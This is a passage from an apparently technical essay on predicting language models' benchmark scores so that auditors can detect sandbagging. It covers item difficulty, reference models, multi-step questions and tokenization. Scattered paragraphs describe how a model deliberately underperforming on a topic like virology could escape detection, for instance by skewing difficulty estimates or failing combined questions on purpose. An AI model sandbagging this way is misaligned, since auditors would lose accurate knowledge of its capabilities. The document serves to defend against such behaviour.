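Some of this could have happened even if the properties had no effect. Hard questions are often hard because of an accidental detail that almost any rewrite might remove, and a rewrite could also make an easy question harder by adding one. But that would only bring the two groups closer together, and here they changed places. The GSM8K questions that started at 25.6% ended above the easier group's starting score, while the easier group fell almost to 25.6%.

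The original scores came from older records and the new ones from fresh runs, so a difference in testing conditions may have affected the size of the changes. It can't explain their directions, because it would have moved all four comparisons the same way. The results are therefore good evidence that these properties cause difficulty, although the averages combine many properties and don't confirm each one separately.

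The rewrites also closely fit the definition of intrinsic difficulty. Shirts are no more obscure than shorts, so the harder version requires no rarer fact than the original. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat's score still fell from 88.1% to 37.3% on the BBH questions the researchers made harder. The experiment included none of the strongest current models, so it is unknown whether their scores would fall as much.

### Comparing what a topic demands with what a model can do

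Cui and colleagues' difficulty estimates depend on the models that supplied the answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this by rating what an item requires (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of a field. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no such demand) to 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. A language model applied all the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

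One of the researchers' examples is a well-known test of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. The question may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers also used these scales to measure 15 language models. They gave each model the items, plotted how its success changed with the level of demand on each scale, and used the curves to assign it an ability on that scale. To predict whether a model will succeed on an item, they compare the model's abilities with the item's demands. In their example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability there is only 2.

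An auditor can predict a model's score on a whole topic from the ability levels its items require. Suppose a model has level 3 ability in logical reasoning, and it correctly answers 70% of items that require level 3 or lower but 30% of items that require more. Two topics have equal document counts. In the first, 10% of the items require level 4 or higher, so the model should score 66%. In the second, 45% do, so it should score 52%. The curve based on document counts predicts the same score for both topics, so the 14-point difference would appear in the residuals.

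The auditor needs the distribution of demand levels, because two topics with the same average can produce different scores. If every item in a topic demands level 2, a model with an ability of 3 should answer them all correctly. If half the items demand level 0 and half demand level 4, the average is still 2, but the model will struggle with half of the items.

One scale, *volume*, measures how much a question bundles together. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every sum is right. It is much harder than a single addition but demands no more skill in arithmetic. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. An auditor who looked only at the score would think the model was worse at addition than it is.

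Another scale, *atypicality*, addresses the fact that models sometimes do well on a common question because they have memorised it, which overstates their ability. A topic full of widely copied questions may therefore score above the curve, and a topic of newly written ones may score lower by comparison. The researchers also rate how hard an item is to guess, which depends largely on whether it offers answer options.

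These results suggest that the right correction differs between models. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, but models that work through a problem at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. Two models of the same size could therefore have different residuals on a topic with many reasoning questions, even if neither is sandbagging.

Zhou and colleagues report that demand levels predicted success on single items better than methods that work directly from an item's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The method has two limitations for an audit. First, five of the scales measure knowledge, and specialised knowledge is usually also rare in training data. Those scales will overlap with a frequency-based prediction, so an auditor who uses both can't tell how much of a gap comes from each. Second, the ability estimates come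 from the model's own answers, so a model can lower them by answering badly. It can't change the demands this way, because they come from the text of the items. An auditor who suspects sandbagging on virology should therefore estimate the model's abilities from other topics.

### Why human difficulty is a poor substitute

Many exam questions come with records of how people did on them, and an auditor might consider using these to correct the prediction. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model difficulty on four exams. It used the answers of 21 language models to estimate each item's difficulty with the same one-parameter model. The human difficulties came from real test-takers, including more than 300 medical students for each item of the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

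The rank correlation between a question's difficulty for people and its difficulty for models was 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.3 on two tests of reading and language, and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models, close to the 75.6% for all medical questions. Difficulty for people therefore does little to predict difficulty for models on that exam. It is more predictive in mathematics, where the share was 32.2% among the hardest questions and 54.6% overall.

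The correlations may be low partly because the exams were too easy for the models. Items that nearly every model solves have similar measured difficulty, so harder medical questions might produce better agreement. People can still judge difficulty better than chance. In the Winogrande data of Cui and colleagues, human annotators agreed with the measured order of difficulty on 73.4% of pairs of items, where guessing would give 50%.

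On these exams, many questions were hard for people and easy for models, but the reverse was rare. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, at most 1.3% were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. An auditor who relies on human difficulty will therefore tend to set the expected score too low. Suppose experts consider a set of virology questions very hard, and the auditor lowers the expected score by 15 points. If the questions are no harder than others for a language model, the model could deliberately score 15 points below its ability and show no residual.

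Asking a language model how hard the items are doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' labels of easy, medium or hard for reading and writing questions with levels established by testing people. The best agreement was 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. All the models had trouble recognising hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

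Models are not much better at judging what is hard for themselves. Li and colleagues found that models gave a higher difficulty rating to an item they got wrong than to one they got right 56% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The best model, GPT-5, reached 67%. Models also have difficulty predicting what is hard for models in general. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw ten examples with measured difficulties, then predicted 35% of the variance in difficulty on GSM8K but only 14% on BBH. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted 4% on each.

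This does not necessarily count against the demand scales and the list of properties, because the language model's labels they rely on answer narrower questions, such as how many objects the solver has to put in order. Cui and colleagues used labels of that kind, let measured data determine how much each property mattered, and predicted 58% of the variance on BBH. An auditor can use a language model to describe the items, but needs test results to know how hard they are.

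### Estimating difficulty from reference models

The most direct check is to give the same items to *reference models*, other models that the auditor uses for comparison. If they also do badly on the topic, its items are probably hard for models in general. The auditor has to exclude the audited model's answers from this estimate of difficulty.

Suppose a model deliberately gives wrong answers to 30 of 100 virology items. An auditor who estimates difficulty from those answers will conclude that the 30 items are hard. The expected score will then equal the actual score, leaving no residual. This problem is most extreme when an item response model is fitted to the audited model's answers alone. The difficulties that make those answers most probable are extremely low for every item the audited model got right and extremely high for every item it got wrong, so they fit any pattern of answers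 perfectly.

The same problem arises even when a model answers honestly. Cui and colleagues, discussing earlier methods for finding groups of items that a model gets wrong, note that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of the items and the model's weaknesses. One model's wrong answers therefore can't show that virology is hard, whether the model is dishonest or just bad at virology.

Some forms of this circularity are easier to miss. If four reference models average 80% on a topic and the auditor adds the audited model, which scored 40%, the average falls to 72% and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. Adding one model to a pool of 5,000 would make almost no difference, but few auditors will have that many. The same circularity arises if the auditor discards questions as "too hard" because the audited model missed them, or asks the audited model to label the questions' demands.

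To avoid this, the auditor first estimates every item's difficulty by fitting the item response model to the reference models alone. The auditor then holds those difficulties fixed and estimates the audited model's ability from its answers on all the other topics. Together, the difficulties and the ability give the probability that the audited model answers each item in the suspect topic correctly. The average of these probabilities is the model's expected score on the topic.

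For example, the frequency curve might predict 65% on virology for a model that scores 48%, a shortfall of 17 points. The model's ability on other topics is 1. Based on the reference models' results, half of the virology items have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 2. The model has a 73% chance of answering each easier item correctly and a 27% chance for each harder one, so its expected score is 50%. The items' difficulty therefore explains 15 of the 17 points. If the reference models had done better on these items and the expected score had been 64%, 16 points would have remained unexplained.

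Leaving the suspect topic out of the ability estimate matters for the same reason as leaving out the model's answers. If virology makes up a tenth of the benchmark and the model deliberately scores 30 points lower there, its overall score drops by three points. The auditor would then expect slightly too low a score on every topic, including virology.

The expected score from reference models replaces the frequency-based prediction. If those models trained on similar data, their scores already reflect the rarity of the facts, so subtracting a further allowance for rarity would count it twice. The scores also reflect other causes that the models share, such as a faulty answer key. To distinguish these from intrinsic difficulty, the auditor has to examine the items, for instance by rating their demands.

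About 20 reference models can be enough to estimate the average difficulty of a topic's items. For an item that about half of the models get right, the standard error of its difficulty is roughly 2/√M, where M is the number of reference models. With 20 models that is 0.45, which is large for a single item, but averaging over 100 items reduces it to about 0.045, or one percentage point of the expected score. Differences in the models' strengths usually matter more than this error. The one-parameter model gives each test-taker a single ability, although some models are better at reasoning and others know more facts. The auditor can measure the effect of these differences by calculating residuals for the reference models as well, leaving each one out of the difficulty estimate in turn. If their virology scores are typically eight points above or below expected, a ten-point shortfall in the audited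 model is not unusual.

The reference models should be about as capable as the audited one, with some weaker and some stronger. If every reference model gets an item right, the data show only that the item is easy for them and set no lower limit on its most probable difficulty. On the medical exam that Li and colleagues used, more than 90% of the models solved three quarters of the items, so their answers provide little information about which of those items are harder. If the reference models are all much weaker than the audited model, they may miss nearly everything, and an item that requires a little thought will look as hard as one that almost nobody can solve.

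The models used to estimate the questions' difficulty also have to be independent of the audited model. A model that another developer fine-tuned from the same base model may have inherited its gaps in knowledge or its tendency to hold back on certain subjects. If several of these models sandbagged on the same virology questions, those questions would look hard, and the audited model's low score would match the expected score.

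## Questions that need several steps

Kandpal and colleagues based their frequency curve on trivia questions, most of which ask for a single fact. Many exam questions need two or more. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" To answer, a model has to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Many documents state each fact, so an auditor who counts documents will expect a high score, but the counts only indicate how likely the model is to know each fact separately. The model also has to get both right at once and use one to find the other.

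### How errors add up

If a model gets each step of a question right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. A model that is 90% accurate on each step would get all the steps of a five-step question right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An auditor who predicted this model's score from its accuracy on single facts would expect 90%, which is 31 points too high.

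| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 4 steps |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 69 steps |

The last column is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains per step matter a great deal in long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds only nine points on single-step questions, but it makes the sequence a model can complete half the time about ten times as long.

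Multi-step questions lower a model's score more on topics it knows less about. If it recalls 90% of the facts on a common topic and 60% on a rare one, its scores on two-step questions will be 81% and 36%, a drop of 9 points on the common topic and 24 on the rare one. A benchmark with the same share of two-step questions in every topic will therefore have a steeper frequency curve than one without them, and a topic will fall below the curve mainly if it has more of them than other topics do. Topics with newer, harder question sets are likely to have more, since Zhou and colleagues note that benchmark designers often make items harder by packing more into each one.

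The product pᵗ is too low when a model's correct steps are concentrated in the same questions. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the questions and has an 80% chance of getting each step right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 90%, but its score on five-step questions is the average of 100% and 33%, or 66%, rather than the 59% that pᵗ gives. The product is also too low for a model that corrects some of its mistakes. If it corrects half of them, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, and its score on five-step questions is 77%.

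A model may also skip the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined Llama 3 3B's internal states as it gave the birth year of a film's director. When it answered correctly, they found no sign of the director in those states before the year appeared. If a model has learned to go straight from the film to the year, its accuracy on the separate steps is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the whole question.

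A model can know every fact a question needs and still fail to combine them. The product is then far too high, and this error is usually larger than the one in the other direction.

### Finding one fact with another

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each new token, information moves up the stack once and can't go back down. A model that has to answer the question about Imagine immediately must therefore complete both steps in a single pass. The lower layers have to identify "the performer of Imagine" as John Lennon, the intermediate entity, whom the question never names. Higher layers then have to combine Lennon with "spouse" and look up Yoko Ono.

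Balesni and colleagues tested this with invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training also included two-step questions with answers. For another 243, it included only the individual facts. The models recalled those facts perfectly and did well on two-step questions about them when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance level.

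The order of the layers could explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. If a model stores Hay's birthplace only in layers below the one where it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse, it identifies Hay too late to retrieve the city. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and the models should have scored around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also retrained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, and it still failed.

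They suggest instead that the model represents Hay differently when Hay is the answer than when Hay is the subject of a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something close to this in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on symbolic facts. By layer 5, the model had identified the intermediate entity in a two-step question. When it answered a single-fact question, the answer was already present at layer 5, so the upper layers only had to learn to convert it into output. They didn't learn to look up another fact about an entity.

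The upper layers did learn this for some facts. The model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as the second step of other questions in training. If it had seen that fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it trained. Accuracy on those questions improved substantially when Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra practice with the single facts in the model's internal format. It also improved when they passed the model's internal results through the same layers a second time.

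This may explain another result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered about 64% of the two-step questions correctly if the steps were independent. Without written reasoning, it answered only about 20% correctly, which was still clearly above chance even though no document could have contained both facts. Ordinary text often uses a well-known fact as the second step of a longer thought, so the model had probably practised using the real facts this way, which it had never done with the birthplace of Hay.

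Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, varied this kind of practice directly. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model recalled 97% of single facts but got only about 1% of two-step questions right, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. After fine-tuning on two-step questions, the best model correctly answered 76% of new ones about those people. It correctly answered only 1% about everyone else, although it recalled 82% of the single facts about them. Larger versions, up to 774 million parameters, did no better without the added text. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether related facts that happen to share a long document could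 have the same effect.

Accurate counts of how often each fact appears can therefore miss what the model needs to combine them. A subject might appear in a million database entries that each state one fact, but hardly ever in prose that connects those facts. Counting documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring this. For the question about Imagine, this means counting documents that mention both the song and Yoko Ono, from which a model could learn to connect the two directly. Balesni and colleagues found that models did better than chance on two-step questions when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document.

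Written reasoning makes most of this unnecessary. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name enters at the bottom of the stack like any other word in the text. The model then only has to name Lennon's spouse, which is a single-fact question. Its score should therefore be close to the product of its accuracies on the separate steps. Written reasoning doesn't supply facts the model never learned, so a model that knows 60% of the facts on a rare topic will still get only about 36% of the two-step questions right.

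### How often models fail to combine facts

Press and colleagues named this failure the *compositionality gap* in 2022. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose steps it answers correctly when asked each one separately. They asked the GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found the gap at every model size, up to 175 billion parameters.

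Khandelwal and Pavlick measured this gap in newer models, on tasks such as going from a book to its author's birth year or from a word to its opposite in Spanish. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to complete another. Over four tasks with 100 items each, the gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning models from the same generation had smaller gaps, 18% for o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its models, so o4-mini's smaller gap may not be due to reasoning alone.

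The same paper also compared 18 tasks for Llama 3 3B. The share of items on which the model knew both steps had no correlation with the share on which it also solved the combination (r² = 0.00). On some tasks it failed to combine the steps for a fifth of the items on which it knew both, and on others for all of them. An auditor who had measured the model's knowledge of every fact could not have predicted from that which tasks it would do badly on.

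*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that chain together facts from the database Wikidata. The models knew every fact involved, so multiplying their accuracies on the single steps gives about 100%. However, they correctly answered only 37–64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. The main difficulty is therefore combining facts from memory. In a related test on artificial networks of linked points, the three models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point two links away only 9–40% of the time. Twelve other models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

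A model like these would lose between 36 and 63 points on two-step questions whose facts it knows. If such questions made up a quarter of one topic and none of the others, the model's score on that topic would fall 9 to 16 points below the curve.

How much accuracy a model loses on multi-step questions depends on the questions. The losses in *ImplicitHop* and *Omanic* (2026) are among the larger ones. In *Omanic*, models that had to answer directly got only about 60% of multi-step questions right even when they had answered every step correctly. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed on at most 18% of two-step questions after answering both parts correctly.

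A current model that is allowed to reason should have little trouble with two-step questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that require linked look-ups in a collection of documents. All six answered every two-step question correctly when the evidence was easy to find. Accuracy was generally lowest at four and five steps, where a GLM model scored 82.3% and 85.7%. The researchers designed each question to take a set number of steps, but they didn't prove that every question needs that many.

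### Long sequences of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task in which each step is easy and the model has all the information it needs. They gave the models a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of its runs would still have been free of mistakes.

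The model's accuracy per turn fell over the task, so multiplying its first-turn accuracy across the turns gave too high an estimate. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they included, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when all the earlier answers were right, but wrong ones still made them less accurate. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier wrong answers no longer reduced their accuracy.

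The researchers also measured how many numbers each model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. Among reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps.

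At that rate, simple arithmetic in an exam question would hardly affect the score. But Sinha and colleagues deliberately made their steps easy, and their task needed no planning. A virology question might require a model to recall a rarely mentioned protein and choose the right method, and the model may fail at either step far more often than at adding two-digit numbers.

### Testing each step separately

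An auditor can measure the effect of multi-step questions by asking about each step separately. Suppose a virology topic has 100 questions like "Which family does the virus that causes chickenpox belong to?" The frequency curve predicts a score of 70%, but the model scores 45% when it has to answer immediately. The auditor splits each question into two, such as "Which virus causes chickenpox?" and "Which family does the varicella-zoster virus belong to?" The model gets 90% of the first kind right and 80% of the second.

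The product is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, which is close to the prediction and 27 points above the score. The model seems to know the facts about as well as expected, and it loses points when it has to combine them. With 100 questions, the score has a standard error of about five points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

The auditor has the answers to both steps for every question, so they don't need to assume independence. Suppose the model got both steps right on 76 questions, a little more than the product suggests. It answered the full question correctly for 43 of these and for 2 of the other 24. It got the full question wrong for the remaining 33 of the 76, so its compositionality gap is 33/76, or 43%.

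The question about the virus's family must name the correct virus, even if the model identified the wrong one. In *Omanic*, the error rate on the fourth step was 33.0% when models had to build on their own earlier answers, and 4.7 percentage points lower when they were given the correct ones. An auditor who multiplied step accuracies measured with the models' own earlier answers would count early mistakes twice and get a product that is too low.

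A large gap could also be deliberate. A model that wanted to hide its knowledge of virology might answer the simple questions honestly, because they look harmless, and fail the full ones on purpose. The auditor should therefore measure the gap on comparable two-step questions from other topics, and in reference models. If the audited model also fails about 43% of the geography questions whose individual steps it can answer, the gap isn't specific to virology. If it fails only 15% of them, it should have answered about 65 of the 76 virology questions correctly and scored about 67% in total, which would leave 22 points unexplained.

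The auditor can then repeat the full questions with reasoning allowed. If the score rises from 45% to 74%, the model answers nearly every question it has the facts for, as expected if its difficulty was combining them without reasoning. The auditor also needs to repeat the single-step questions with reasoning allowed, because if those scores rose just as much, the gain would have little to do with combining facts.

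Even a gap that closes completely doesn't prove that the model was honest, because an instruction to work step by step can also elicit hidden ability. A model that held back when it answered immediately might do better once it had to write out its reasoning. The score would rise under either explanation, so the auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart. A gap that stays open doesn't prove sandbagging either, since o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still failed to combine 18% and 31% of what they knew, respectively, despite their reasoning.

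The wrong answers can help identify the cause. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave 20 two-step questions to three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models recalled at least 19 of the 20 facts for each step but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions. Their wrong answers were typically the intermediate entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. If the audited model often answers "varicella-zoster virus" when asked for the virus's family, it has probably also stopped after the first step. A sandbagging model could imitate this error, but it could just as easily name the wrong family.

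## Tokenization and the language of the question

A question can also be hard because of the form in which the model receives its text. A program called a *tokenizer* first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and passes only their numbers to the model. Even if the names of two viruses appear equally often in the training data, one may be a single token and the other may be split into six.

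### How a tokenizer splits text

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at well over 100,000 tokens. In English, "t" and "h" merge early and "th" and "e" soon after, so "the" becomes one token. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

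A common word such as "water" ends up as one token because its letters occur together so often. A rare technical name doesn't occur often enough for that, so the tokenizer builds it from pieces of other words. It might split "varicella", the medical name for chickenpox, into "var", "ic" and "ella", which are also found in "various", "public" and "umbrella". *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an equally arbitrary real split, in which the small model Phi-3.5-mini receives "antibiotics" as "ant", "ib", "iot" and "ics".

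A tokenizer can split a word in the wrong place even when its vocabulary contains the right pieces. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the German word "Rathaus" (city hall), which consists of "Rat" and "haus". A tokenizer built mostly on English text first merges the "t" and "h" in the middle, and then can no longer divide the word between them.

*Fertility* is the average number of tokens per word:

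fertility = number of tokens / number of words

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani et al., 2025) measured between 1.22 and 1.27 for English with six tokenizers, with almost no difference between news and informal writing. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared the same texts in different languages and found averages of 1.23 for English, 1.52 for French, 2.25 for Polish and 3.09 for Greek. Tokenizers also differ. The Ukrainian word for "responsibility" takes four tokens in Gemma 2 and nine in Qwen3.

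Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, can hide the splits that matter most. Suppose a 30-word virology question has 28 words of one token each and two protein names of six tokens each. Its fertility is 40/30, or 1.33, barely above the figure for ordinary English, although the answer depends on the two names. Nayeem and colleagues therefore propose a different measure, the share of words on a fixed list that a tokenizer keeps whole. An auditor could apply it to a list of names from the topic being tested.

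### Names in pieces

When a name is a single token, the model can store what it learns about the name under that token. Otherwise, it first has to combine several tokens, each of which also appears in other words.

Pawar and colleagues tested whether this leads to more mistakes. They gave seven tasks, including geography questions and programming, to four models from the Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. For each input, they calculated a penalty that was higher when the pieces of its split words were hard to predict from the preceding text. For example, "antibiotics" gets a lower penalty after "Bacteria is winning the war against" than after "It is winning the war against". In 17 of the 28 combinations of task and model, the inputs that led to wrong answers had a significantly higher average penalty. Chance alone would produce one or two such results.

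However, 17 significant combinations was the highest count among the 12 measures Pawar and colleagues report, and a simple count of split words was significant in only 12 combinations. On the geography questions, Llama's result was reversed, with more split words in the questions it answered correctly. They call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors and claim only a correlation.

Rarity could produce the same correlation, because tokenizers split rare words more often. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined how 12 tokenizers treat first names from Florida's voter register. Among the more common names, a one-standard-deviation increase in log frequency nearly tripled the odds that at least one tokenizer had the name as a single token. Correcting for frequency therefore also corrects for part of the effect of splitting.

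To separate the effect of tokenization from that of frequency, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names with similar frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token in all three models they examined, and the other was two or three tokens. The two kinds of name still led to different internal states. In a prompt about a fellowship application, for example, the model gave different probabilities to adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" depending on which kind of name the applicant had. The experiment didn't measure the accuracy of answers. The researchers also matched the names by their frequency in voter records rather than in training data, where the multi-token names may still have been rarer.

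Splitting could be harmful for drug names, since their endings carry meaning and a tokenizer may cut through them. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how models use these endings. In 653 real drug names, they replaced the beginning, the ending, or both with invented syllables, turning "ampicillin" into "dimicillin", for example. They then measured how much each change lowered the probability of the right definition in a multiple-choice question.

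The model OLMo 3 7B relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the full name for 115. For another 384, it didn't reliably tell the real name from an invented word, and it chose the right definition only about a fifth of the time. How much a model relied on the ending was not significantly associated with how the tokenizer split the name. But OLMo relied more on endings for rarer drugs when it had to choose a definition.

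A rare drug can therefore be easy or hard depending on what the question asks. A model can often get seliciclib's drug class right from the ending "-ciclib" alone. But when OLMo had to write about seliciclib itself, it described the targets and clinical trials of other drugs with the same ending. Two topics with equally rare drugs could lie on opposite sides of the frequency curve if the questions in one are mostly about drug classes and those in the other are mostly about individual drugs.

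### Letters, digits and chemical notation

Models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry" partly because tokens also hide the letters inside them. *CharBench* (2025), a large set of questions about the letters in words, reports average accuracies of 43.6% and 32.3% on some of its tasks. Accuracy at counting letters depended more on the length of the word and the number of letters to count than on how the tokenizer had split the word. Models did worse at locating a letter if it was inside a longer token.

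Giving a model the spelling of its tokens solves only part of the problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it, and accuracy on letter counting improved by 14.8%. But the models still wrote "wheat" when asked to spell "wheat" backwards, a task that requires a procedure as well as knowledge of the letters.

Few exam questions ask about letters, but a genetics topic might include questions that require finding or counting something in a DNA sequence. A model that reasons in writing can copy out the sequence one letter at a time, although this doesn't always work. According to *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored only 50% on tasks with strings of 30 to 40 characters.

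Numbers are a problem when a tokenizer groups their digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for groups of up to three digits. Llama 3.1 8B forms these groups from the left, according to *IGC* (2025). Its tokenizer therefore splits 1234 into "123" and "4", and 12345 into "123" and "45". The token "123" stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, so the model can't add the two numbers token by token.

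Commas can help by marking off groups of three from the right, so that "234" and "345" line up. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this grouping improved arithmetic on whole numbers by up to 20%. Newer models are less sensitive to how a number is written. In tests for *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), most models did arithmetic about as well with formatted numbers as with plain ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. An auditor who adds commas should therefore first check on ordinary sums that the commas don't lower the score.

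Models still have difficulty with chemical notation. SMILES is a common format that represents each molecule as a line of characters, such as CCO for ethanol. *ChemInsight* (2026) reports that models converted common names into SMILES correctly in 29.4% to 56.6% of cases, and into systematic chemical names in 44.5% to 78.8%. They did better on questions about the compounds' properties, where reasoning models scored about 90% and others 76%. A model could therefore score much lower on a topic whose questions give molecules only as SMILES than on one whose questions name them, even if it knows the same facts about both.

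Going from SMILES to a systematic name is harder still. *SpecMol* (2025) reports an accuracy of at most 6% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. That figure comes from comparing the structures that the names describe, so a valid alternative name would have counted as correct. Scoring that accepts only one name could produce lower figures, because a molecule can have several valid systematic names, as *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

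Tokenization is probably not the only reason. In *CoTox* (2025), which used models to predict whether molecules are toxic, every model except Llama 3.1 70B did better with systematic names than with SMILES. A systematic name states which rings and chemical groups a molecule contains, while a reader of SMILES has to work them out from the connections between atoms. A SMILES question is therefore also a multi-step question, however the tokenizer splits the string.

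### Languages with high fertility

Fertility and models' scores both differ most between languages. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that native speakers translated into 16 African languages. It covers elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law, with roughly 100 questions per subject in each language. The researchers could calculate fertility for every model except o1, whose tokenizer isn't public. For each of the other ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against fertility, with one point per language.

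All 50 lines sloped downwards. The slope was significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a score 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower. On average, the 11 models scored 30 points lower in the African languages than in English.

All 50 slopes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the lines all use the same languages. If a few of these languages have high fertility and are hard for models for some other reason, every line will slope downwards. None of the 12 strongest results come from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1, but these models may still be affected. GPT-4o lost about 15 points per additional token on geography and microeconomics, although these slopes had large standard errors.

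The two reasoning models had the smallest gaps between English and the African languages:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 90.6% | 75.6% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% | 67.1% | 22.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 49.6% | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 62.2% | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4% | 54.0% | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.8% | 51.1% | 34.7 |

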